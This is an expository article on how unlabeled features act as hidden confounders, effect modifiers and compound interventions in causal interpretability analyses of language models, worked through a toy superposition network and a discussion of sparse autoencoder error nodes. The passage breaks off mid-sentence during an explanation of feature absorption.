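# Unobserved features as hidden confounders in causal analyses of neural network internals

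## Activations, features and what it means for a variable to be hidden

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the network's behaviour from the numbers those steps produce. Many of their conclusions are causal. They may report, for example, that some internal property of a language model causes it to refuse harmful requests. In medicine or economics, a standard objection to such a conclusion is that a hidden confounder, something nobody measured, may have produced both the supposed cause and the outcome. It is unclear whether this objection applies to neural networks, because researchers can record and overwrite every number inside one, but they mostly cannot say which properties of the input those numbers represent.

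### Activations and features

An activation (or state) is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network computes at one place for one input. Most language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token from layer to layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens, while others, called MLP layers, transform each token's vector separately. Each component adds its result to a running sum called the residual stream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, describes the stream as a passive channel holding the original input vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. A vector taken late in the stream therefore combines the outputs of many components, on many subjects.

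Components make poor units of explanation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons (single entries of an activation) respond to several kinds of input, and that attention heads do too. Researchers therefore look for features: properties of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activations. If feature *i* has direction $w_i$ and takes the value $f_i$ on some input, the activation is a weighted sum:

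$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

In this equation, *d*, the number of features, can exceed the number of dimensions of *h*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than an activation has dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because the directions overlap and a reading along one of them also picks up the others. Rare features seldom occur together, so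 interference between them stays low. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so large activations have room for many more features.

Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far this generalised to real networks. They also could not settle on a definition of "feature". They hesitated to require that a feature be understandable to humans, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no human has yet understood. So some features may lack a label because nobody has looked for them, and others because no word for them exists.

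By September 2026 the theory had become much more precise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap but a specified decoder can still recover each feature to a stated tolerance. Recovery depends heavily on the decoder. For two sparse features stored in one dimension, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. But these results start from features the theorist chose. In a trained network the features are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues point out, and researchers have to estimate them from activations or weights.

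Causal analyses of network internals mostly use four tools. A probe is a classifier or regression trained to read a named property from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, without requiring anyone to name properties in advance. It expresses each activation as a weighted sum of a few latents plus a reconstruction error. Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with its value from a run on another input. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to an activation. Training a probe or an SAE involves only observing the network's activations, whereas patching and steering change them during a run.

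### Causal models, and three questions about refusal

A causal model consists of variables, arrows between them, and a rule that computes each variable from those with arrows pointing into it. People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, although lighters are harmless to the lungs. Smoking is a confounder here because it has arrows to both carrying a lighter and getting lung cancer. If a survey doesn't record smoking, the confounder is hidden. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) explains that people who receive different treatments may differ systematically in their hidden characteristics, so a difference in their outcomes may not be an effect of the treatment.

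The remedy is to intervene on the variable with the do-operation, written do(lighter = yes), which fixes its value from outside, deletes every arrow into it and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Handing out lighters by coin toss cuts the arrow from smoking to lighters, so the association between lighters and cancer disappears. *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding* (2012) explains that randomising a variable breaks the influence of its natural causes, so any correlation that remains between it and another variable is due to its effect on that variable.

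The estimand is the exact quantity that a study is meant to estimate. It is identifiable if the available evidence and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question, with refusal as their example. The observational question is whether certain activations are associated with refusal. A researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refused, and checks whether the representation at some layer predicts the refusals. Success shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.

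The interventional question is whether changing the activations changes the refusals. To answer it, the researcher overwrites the representation with a fixed value, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares refusal rates. A difference shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, or whether the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal). A counterfactual question and its answer apply only to a single run. For example, given that a particular jailbreak worked, what change to the activations in that run would have made the model refuse?

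Evidence that settles one kind of question does not settle the next kind up, but papers in the field are often worded as if it did. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. This was a pilot study of how sentences can be read, so it is weak evidence that the findings themselves are wrong.

Work with dictionaries most often goes wrong in the step from observing to intervening, because researchers tend to find latents by correlation and then use them for edits. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which the language model Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the latent that ranked first on an observational score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing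 the latent that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact to illustrate the problem, but they also prove a general result. Ordinary prompts vary activations in only some directions. Two networks could agree on every activation that the prompts produce and still respond differently to a change in another direction, so no statistic computed from observed activations and outputs can, in general, determine the effect of such a change.

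The gradient offers a solution to this problem. It measures the local sensitivity of the output to each number in the activation, and anyone with full access to the network can compute it. Across four pairs of model and dictionary, when removing a single latent had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

### Why full access seems to abolish hidden confounding

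The gradient is one example of a general advantage, which is that a network is a known program. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a causal model: $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, $Y = f_3(H_2)$, where *X* is the input, the *H*s are activations and *Y* is the output. The model has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention determine every other value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) expresses the same idea in the slogan that the compute graph is the causal graph. The architecture specifies which causal arrows exist, something an epidemiologist has to argue for.

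Experiments are also easier on networks. No one can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, note that networks do not have this problem. After "The nurse said that", their language model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. They changed "nurse" to "man", ran the sentence again, and got 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Both outcomes come from the same sentence, so there is no second group that might differ in some unrecorded way. Researchers can intervene on an internal activation in the same way. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) observes that this access far exceeds what experimenters have for even the simplest organisms,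 such as the worm *C. elegans*.

This might suggest that hidden confounding does not matter for networks. *Computationally and statistically efficient learning of causal Bayes nets using path queries* (2017), which is not about interpretability, argues that hidden common causes are not a problem if an experimenter can intervene on every variable in turn, because each intervention removes the "hidden edges" they create. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses a design that rules out unmeasured confounding between a single layer of concept representations and the output, because every path from input to output runs through that layer.

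At the level of activations, an intervention can rule out hidden confounding. Suppose a researcher overwrites the residual stream at one layer, for every token, with values that don't depend on the original input. The later layers receive no other information from that input, so any resulting change in the output is an effect of the overwritten activation.

### Why it comes back with features

Researchers are rarely interested in a particular activation. They usually want to make claims like "this feature causes refusal", and a feature is not one of the program's variables. Joshi and colleagues write *a* for the raw activations and $h = \phi(a)$ for a representation computed from them by a map $\phi$ that the analyst chooses or trains. Mueller and colleagues similarly note that the coefficients defining a direction are not part of the network's own computation, and that researchers cannot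 try every direction, as they could every neuron, because there are infinitely many.

Observational evidence is still fully open to the objection that an unobserved common cause may explain a correlation. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refused a request because of an underlying concept of toxicity or because of a surface correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Joshi and colleagues make the more general point that an earlier layer may encode another concept that the analyst has not considered and that affects both the activations under study and the refusal. Sometimes the common cause is in the conversation itself, as in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024), where the topic influences both the question a user asks and how harmful the reply is. An analyst can record the topic and adjust for it, but can't do the same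 for an unlabeled feature.

Interventions raise a different problem, because the do-operation cuts the arrows into a variable and so presupposes that someone can set that variable by itself. Total cholesterol is the standard example of how this can fail. Researchers believe that LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and that HDL cholesterol lowers it. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) points out that "an intervention on total cholesterol" is therefore not well defined, because it does not specify how much of each kind changes. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives a simplified numerical version in which each kind is either high (1) or low (0). The chance of disease is 10% when only HDL is high and 90% when only LDL is high, although total cholesterol is 1 in both cases. Even if an experimenter assigned totals at random, which would remove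 any confounding, the result would still depend on which kind of cholesterol the pills contained.

Activation patching can change several features at once. Suppose a researcher copies an activation from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one, and the model now refuses. The copied vector carries the harmfulness of the original request along with its topic, its tone, and any other features present, whether or not the researcher has identified them. The experiment shows the effect of replacing the whole vector, but it doesn't isolate the effect of harmfulness. It is a compound intervention, meaning one that is intended to change a single variable but also changes others. The other features aren't strictly confounders, because no common cause is involved, but as with confounding, the researcher may credit harmfulness with an effect that another feature produced.

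Narrower edits can still change concepts they don't target. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steered with dictionary latents for known concepts and measured the effect on each concept. With every dictionary, steering changed the intended concept but also significantly changed unrelated ones, whether or not the concepts had been strongly correlated in the dictionary's training data. The researchers could detect this spillover because they had labels for the other concepts. They could not check for spillover onto unlabeled features in the same way.

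In a second paper, *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list the assumption that would remove the worry. They call it feature completeness, meaning that the dictionary captures every causally relevant feature. None of the ten interpretability papers they read closely had a section stating the assumptions its causal claims needed. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it is weak evidence of how common the omission is, but it includes some of the best-known work in the field.

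### Unlabeled is not unmeasured

The two sides are mostly talking about different variables. Full access to a network removes hidden confounding for activations, but it does not determine how to divide an activation into features.

An unlabeled feature differs from other unmeasured variables because it affects later layers only through numbers that the researcher has already recorded. If a survey never asked about smoking, the data contain no answers for an epidemiologist to copy or hold fixed. The researcher can copy an unlabeled feature, hold it fixed or replay it without identifying it, provided that they do the same to the whole activation. However, they cannot hold the feature fixed while changing a neighbouring one, because that requires knowing how to separate the two. Superposition makes this harder because the features' directions overlap.

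The same split explains an apparent disagreement about counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) relies throughout on counterfactuals about what a later neuron would have done on a given input if an earlier one had taken another value. These are easy to check by changing the earlier neuron's value and rerunning the network. But no particular rerun corresponds to the question "Would the model have answered if it had not represented this request as harmful, everything else being equal?" until someone has specified which part of the activation is the harmfulness and which part is everything else.

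An unlabeled feature can also make a result misleading even if the intervention does not change that feature. Suppose that steering along some direction produces refusals only when a second, unlabeled feature is present. The measured effect is then an average over the test prompts, and it will change on a set of prompts where the second feature is rarer or more common. The second feature is called a hidden effect modifier. A network small enough to work through by hand can show this problem alongside the other errors.

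## A small network in which an unlabeled feature causes four errors

The network in this example reads a text and stores three features in one activation, *h*, which has only two dimensions. Feature 1 is "mentions December" and feature 3 is "mentions Christmas". Feature 2 stays off throughout, so its meaning doesn't matter, but it needs a direction too, and three directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane. Each feature has a value *z*, which is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The directions are

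$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

and the activation is their weighted sum, $h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3$. From this the network computes one output, say a score that makes "presents" more likely as the next word:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(d_3 \cdot h - 0.6)$$

The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It measures how far *h* extends along $d_3$. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Since $d_1 \cdot d_3 = 0.6$, the December and Christmas directions overlap. Writing out *h* gives

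$$y = \text{ReLU}(0.6 z_1 + 0.8 z_2 + z_3 - 0.6)$$

This output detects Christmas. A mention of December also adds to its input through the overlap, and the −0.6 offset cancels that addition when December appears alone. The offset also weakens the response to Christmas itself, from 1 to 0.4. Elhage and colleagues saw the same arrangement in their toy networks, which learned negative offsets that let the ReLU remove small amounts of interference.

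The analyst can read both entries of *h*, knows the formula for *y* and can overwrite any number in the network, but has labeled only feature 1. With feature 2 off, there are four possible states:

| December ($z_1$) | Christmas ($z_3$) | Activation *h* | Reading along $d_1$ | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
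| 1 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Real networks also have more features than dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, note that the language model Llama 3 8B has 4,096-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. Some of the directions it uses to choose the next token must therefore overlap.

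### Misreading

The analyst measures feature 1 by projecting *h* onto $d_1$. A text that mentions Christmas but not December gives a reading of 0.6, as if December were partly present. This is a misreading, in which the measured value of one feature includes a contribution from another.

Shi and colleagues split any linear reading into signal, cross-talk from other features, and a residual for whatever the listed features don't explain. Here the residual is zero and the reading is

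$$d_1 \cdot h = z_1 + 0.6 z_3$$

so all of the 0.6 is cross-talk. Nothing in the number itself distinguishes it from a genuine weak mention of December.

Projecting onto $v = (1, -0.75)$ is a better readout. It gives $z_1 - 0.75 z_2$, which is exactly right when feature 2 is off. The analyst could find $v$ without labeling Christmas, by training a probe on texts in which the two features vary separately. But $v$ gives the wrong value on texts that contain feature 2. No linear readout would be right on every text, because it would have to be perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is.

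### Common cause

Now suppose that every text in the sample is either a holiday letter, which mentions both December and Christmas, or a recipe, which mentions neither. A holiday letter turns on both $z_1$ and $z_3$. *y* is 0 for recipes and 1.0 for letters, and because December is the only labeled feature, the whole difference looks like an effect of December.

In the table of states, December (feature 1) alone adds nothing to the output, Christmas (feature 3) alone adds 0.4, and both together add 1.0. Switching feature 1 from off to on while leaving feature 3 as it was therefore adds 0.6 for letters, where feature 3 is on, and 0 for recipes, where it is off. If half the texts are letters, the average effect is 0.3, but the analyst's comparison gives 1.0. In general, a common-cause error occurs when something upstream drives both the labeled feature and an unlabeled feature that affects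 the output, and the analyst attributes their joint effect to the labeled one.

Collecting more letters and recipes would not help. Epidemiologists who adjust for a third variable need both treated and untreated cases at each of its values, a requirement that Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) call positivity in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. This sample does not meet that requirement, because it has no letters without December and no recipes with it. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for methods that learn concepts from natural variation in text. If sentiment and topic always change together, such a method cannot recover either one separately. In the toy network, a probe trained on this sample could equally well learn *v* or $d_1$, since either direction, suitably scaled, separates letters from recipes perfectly.

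There is some evidence that features with a common cause also tend to have overlapping directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in stretches of Wikipedia text. When they left it little room, or penalised large weights, it stored related words in similar directions. The direction for "Christmas" overlapped with those for the months it occurs with, so a mention of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". Earlier toy models had treated such overlap as noise to filter out. The inputs were word lists and the network was not a language model, but its clusters of related words resemble ones that researchers have found in language models. If language models follow the same pattern, misreading will be most common among the features that are also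 hardest to separate by observation.

Whole-state patching avoids the common-cause error at the level of activations. The analyst runs the network on a recipe, replaces *h* with the vector (1.6, 0.8) from a letter, and sees *y* rise from 0 to 1.0. This is the correct effect of replacing the whole activation, but the analyst cannot tell from it which feature was responsible. If the network computed $\text{ReLU}(v \cdot h)$ instead, its output would depend on December alone (with feature 2 off), and the same patch would still raise it from 0 to 1.0.

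### Hidden effect modifier

To isolate December's effect, the analyst can add $d_1$ to the activation, which makes the same change to *h* as a mention of December would. On a recipe, *h* becomes (1, 0) and *y* stays at 0. On a text that mentions Christmas, *h* goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.6, 0.8) and *y* rises from 0.4 to 1.0. The effect of the edit is 0 in one case and 0.6 in the other because only the second text mentions Christmas, a feature the edit doesn't change.

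Christmas is therefore a hidden effect modifier, and it causes an error when the analyst treats an average effect as a constant. If 10% of the test texts mention Christmas, the average effect of adding $d_1$ is 0.06, and an analyst might reasonably report that December hardly matters. If 90% mention it, the average is 0.54. Each average is correct for its own sample but doesn't predict the effect in the other. An analyst who doesn't know whether a new text mentions Christmas can say only that the effect will be 0 or 0.6.

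The modification comes from the ReLU. Just before that step, adding $d_1$ raises the total by 0.6 whether or not the text mentions Christmas. Igelström and colleagues note that effect modification in general depends on the scale of measurement, so an effect can be constant when measured as a difference but vary when measured as a ratio. Similarly, an analyst of a language model can measure changes in a token's raw score or in its probability, and a hidden modifier may show up on only one of these scales.

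### Compound intervention

Researchers often remove a feature instead of adding it, commonly by subtracting the activation's whole component along the feature's direction. Here, that means setting the first entry of *h* to zero.

Suppose the analyst does this to a text that mentions Christmas but not December. Feature 1 is absent, so removing it should change nothing, but *h* goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and *y* falls from 0.4 to 0.04. An analyst who trusted the reading of 0.6 would conclude that a weak mention of December had produced nine tenths of the output, when the removed component actually came from Christmas. The edited vector equals $0.8 d_2$, so later computations would receive the same activation as if feature 2 were active at 0.8.

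The edit also goes wrong when feature 1 is present. On a holiday letter, it cuts *y* from 1.0 to 0.04, whereas removing only December, by subtracting $d_1$ once, cuts it to 0.4. The edit is a compound intervention because it was meant to remove December but also changed what Christmas contributes to the activation. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call the related problem with total cholesterol an ambiguous manipulation.

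In this network, the compound intervention results from the misreading. The analyst subtracted 0.6 units of December because the projection gave 0.6. With the better readout *v*, the analyst would subtract nothing from the Christmas-only text and exactly one unit from the letter, and both outputs would be the correct 0.4.

Another approach is to reduce the overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove an upper limit on the unintended effect of an edit. This limit grows with the square of the edit's size and with the average squared overlap between directions. They then fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlapping directions, and retrained the model to work with it. While the model solved arithmetic word problems, they switched off the latent for one man's name and switched on another's. The new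 name appeared in the answer about 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with none. The gain is less clear on other measures. With the two weaker penalties, the rest of the answer changed slightly more than with no penalty. Because they altered the model to suit the autoencoder, the result is only weak evidence of how cleanly anyone could edit the original model.

### Which errors depend on overlap

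Suppose the network dropped feature 2 and stored Christmas along $(0, 1)$, perpendicular to December. A text that mentioned only Christmas would then give a December reading of 0, and removing the December component would not change the text's activation. The misreading and compound intervention errors would therefore disappear.

The common-cause error remains without overlap, and is arguably worse. The output becomes $\text{ReLU}(z_3 - 0.6)$, which doesn't depend on December, yet *y* still goes from 0 to 0.4 between recipes and letters, and the analyst still attributes the change to December. Effect modification doesn't need overlap either. This output no longer shows it, but $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_3 - 1)$ does, because it is positive only when both features are present. Adding December changes that output by 0 without Christmas and by 1 with it.

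In larger networks, misreading and compound intervention can also arise without overlapping features. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features although nothing is in superposition, so reading a single neuron leads to misreading, and deleting one is a compound intervention. Whole-state patching is a compound intervention whatever the angles, as in the refusal example.

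Measurements on language models also suggest that overlap only partly explains the side effects of steering. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards one behaviour at a time, such as thoroughness, and scored the replies on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, but the similarity of the steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. The side effects may not all result from compound interventions, since some may be ordinary consequences of the intended change. For example, a more thorough answer will usually be less concise.

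### Why only the common cause is confounding

Loosely speaking, an unlabeled feature "confounds" the analyst in all four cases, but the technical meaning is narrower. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) defines confounding using potential outcomes, which are the outcomes each unit would have with and without the treatment. There is no confounding if these potential outcomes are statistically independent of the treatment each unit actually received.

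The sample of letters and recipes fails this test. A letter would produce 1.0 with feature 1 on and 0.4 with it off, while a recipe would produce 0 either way. The texts that have feature 1 are therefore exactly the ones with higher potential outcomes. A causal diagram shows this as the back-door path December ← holiday letter → Christmas → output, which starts at the supposed cause, runs backwards along an arrow, and then leads to the outcome. Holding either the type of text or feature 3 fixed would block the path, so each counts as a confounder under VanderWeele and Shpitser's definition.

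Randomisation removes confounding but not the other errors. Suppose the analyst takes a mixed set of texts, none of which mentions December, and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to add $d_1$. Potential outcomes are now independent of the treatment. The average effect still depends on the share of texts that mention Christmas, because that feature modifies the effect. The projection onto $d_1$ is also still 0.6 too high on those texts. If the analyst instead tosses the coin to decide whether to remove the December component, and half of the texts mention Christmas, removal will lower *y* by 0.18 on average, even though the December feature was absent from every text.

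Epidemiologists have separate names for these problems, which Igelström and colleagues define. Misreading is a form of measurement bias. A compound intervention is close to a violation of consistency, the assumption that a treatment has only one version. Igelström and colleagues treat effect modification as part of defining an effect and don't list it among the biases. This fits the toy network, where 0.06 and 0.54 were both correct averages.

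Each error also needs its own check. Several of the checks below require texts known to lack the labeled property. The analyst has to establish this from the texts themselves, because the internal reading may be wrong.

| Error | What is hidden | Studies it affects | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | An unlabeled feature that contributes to the reading | Probes, projections and dictionary readings | A reading above zero on texts that lack the labeled property |
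| Common cause | A property of the input that also turns on an unlabeled feature | Studies that correlate a feature with the output, or compare different inputs | Texts in which the two features come apart, or an edit that changes only the labeled feature |
| Hidden effect modifier | An unlabeled feature that changes the size of the effect | Steering, patching and single-feature edits that report an average | Effects that differ widely between texts, or averages that shift between samples |
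| Compound intervention | An unlabeled feature that the edit also changes | Removal of directions or neurons, subspace patching, and whole-state patching if the analyst credits one feature | A change in output when the edit removes the labeled feature from texts that lack it; for whole-state patching, a similar effect when the two texts don't differ in that feature |

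## How much of an activation can be resolved into features, and is the answer unique?

All four errors in the toy network came from a feature that the analyst had not identified. The most direct remedy is to identify every feature, which researchers usually attempt with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder may leave part of the activation unexplained, or it may explain the whole activation with the wrong features.

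### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. In the basic design that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, an encoder first turns the activation *h* into a list of latent values, usually much longer than *h* itself:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

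A decoder then rebuilds the activation from those values:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets *b* to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activation. The second adds up the latent values, so every active latent increases the loss, and λ sets by how much. Another design, TopK, drops the second term and instead sets all but the *K* largest latent values to zero. After training, a researcher or another language model looks at the texts on which a latent is most active and describes what they have in common.

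The remainder, $e = h - \hat{h}$, is the part of the activation that the decoder fails to reconstruct. An analyst can compute it exactly without knowing which features it contains, as with a whole activation.

A dictionary can leave a remainder of zero and still have the wrong features. Suppose an analyst gives the toy network a dictionary with two latents, along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both entries of *h* are nonnegative in all four possible states, so this dictionary reconstructs every state perfectly. But it has no latent for Christmas. A text that mentions only Christmas activates the December latent at 0.6 and the other latent at 0.8, which is the same misreading as before.

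### Measuring the remainder

Dictionaries are usually scored by the share of the activations' variance they explain. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a high score can hide large errors. Many language models produce "massive activations" on a few tokens, with some entries far larger than the rest, and these can concentrate most of the variance in a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction holds about 99.9% of the variance, so a dictionary that reconstructs it accurately will score close to 100% however poorly it reconstructs everything else. Their dictionary for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, dictionaries with 64 active latents missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance.

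Part of this error is avoidable. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back after, the error fell by a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models. The distortion also varies among published dictionaries. In the Gemma Scope 2 collection, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about twice the overall share.

Massive activations can also make a dictionary look worse than it is on ordinary text. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), the SAEs reconstructed these activations poorly, and at layers 6–15 of Qwen3-8B fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error. A high score, however, doesn't by itself show that a dictionary has found what a network learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compared SAEs for a trained and an untrained copy of the small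 model Pythia-70M, and they explained about the same share of variance in both, even though the untrained copy had learned nothing from text.

A more direct test is to run the model with $\hat{h}$ in place of *h* and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", which can make the reconstruction sound better than it is. Suppose the model's loss is 2 normally, 3 with the reconstruction, and 12 when the activation is set to zero. The dictionary has recovered 90% of the loss, but the rise from 2 to 3 means the model typically gives the correct token about 37% of its former probability. Shi and colleagues note that some studies use the average activation as the baseline instead of zero, and the two kinds of score aren't comparable.

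Variance is also a poor guide to causal influence. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on the vectors that represent concepts in a language model. The experimenters swapped a component with only 6–7% of a vector's variance for the matching component of a second concept. The second concept then appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped everything else in the vector instead. The experiment didn't involve an SAE's remainder, but it is a reason not to assume that a small remainder has a small effect.

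*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) had earlier found a good deal of structure in the remainder. Linear functions of the original activation could predict about half of the remainder, though this figure varied widely between dictionaries, and often over 90% of the variation in its size. Large and small dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part contains features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, and that the rest may be different in kind. When they put the dictionary's output into the model, both parts of the remainder worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

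Even a very large dictionary might not eliminate the remainder. Shi and colleagues report that the curve Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B levels off with about 19% of the variance unexplained. This limit is not proven, because it is extrapolated to dictionaries larger than any that had been trained and applies to only one training method.

Engels and colleagues also discuss Gurnee's puzzling 2024 finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harmed predictions more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Later researchers found that this gap disappeared when they moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. Plausibly, SAE errors tend to lie in directions the model normally uses, where a small change matters more.

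### Error nodes in circuits

To explain a particular behaviour, researchers usually look for a circuit, a small set of a network's parts that is enough to produce it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE latents. They also included each remainder as a single "error node", so that the decomposed network still computed exactly what the original did.

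One of their tasks was choosing the right verb after a singular or plural subject. For each node, they estimated how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if the node took its value from "The teachers" during a run on "The teacher". They kept the nodes with the largest effects as the circuit and tested it by setting every other node to its average value. They left the earliest layers out of this test. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's.

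Removing the error nodes in attention and MLP layers did moderate damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. So circuits that looked like explanations in terms of nameable latents also depended on vectors that nobody could interpret.

Some of this damage may occur only because an activation without its remainder is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study from an AI Safety Camp project, offers some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. The study repeated the removal experiment on Gemma-2 2B with similar results. It also found that patching in error nodes from a sentence with the other kind of subject pushed the model towards the other verb form. If error nodes only kept activations looking normal, patching them should not have this effect, so they presumably carry information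 about the subject.

In the same project, one circuit of about 1,000 nodes accounted for an average of 53% of the model's performance on prompts where the model was confident. But the circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the others. A hidden effect modifier would produce this pattern, although the project did not identify one.

Anthropic's circuit-tracing work has the same gap. Its method replaces a model's MLP layers with transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. Error nodes then supply whatever the transcoders get wrong on a given prompt. The substitute's output therefore matches the original's by construction, and the match is not evidence that the named latents explain the behaviour. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, paths containing no error node carried 61% of the weighted influence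 from input to output, compared with 37% for an earlier kind of transcoder. Some of the improvement may reflect shorter paths, which have fewer chances to meet an error node. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Error nodes are still in use. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to image-generating diffusion models, uses one set for reconstruction errors in MLP layers and another for truncation errors. An analyst can sometimes put an upper bound on how much such nodes could affect the result without identifying anything inside them, but a graph that contains them isn't a complete list of causes.

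### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Even a dictionary that leaves no remainder might not be the only one that fits. One sign of this is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a latent with several narrower ones. For example, a latent for apostrophes becomes several latents for apostrophes in different contexts. Splitting might reflect finer distinctions inside the network, but it can also happen when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who drew data from two clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. Dictionaries that are too small instead merge correlated features into one latent.

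A subtler failure is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues (2025) derived for hierarchical features. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "is the word *short*", with the two perpendicular and of length 1. Every token with the second feature also has the first. The natural dictionary has one latent for each feature. On "short", whose activation is $w_1 + w_2$, both latents take the value 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2 (leaving out λ).

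Now change the dictionary. The second latent gets the direction $w_1 + w_2$, and the encoder computes the first latent by projecting onto $w_1 - w_2$. On other words beginning with S, the first latent still equals 1. On "short" it equals

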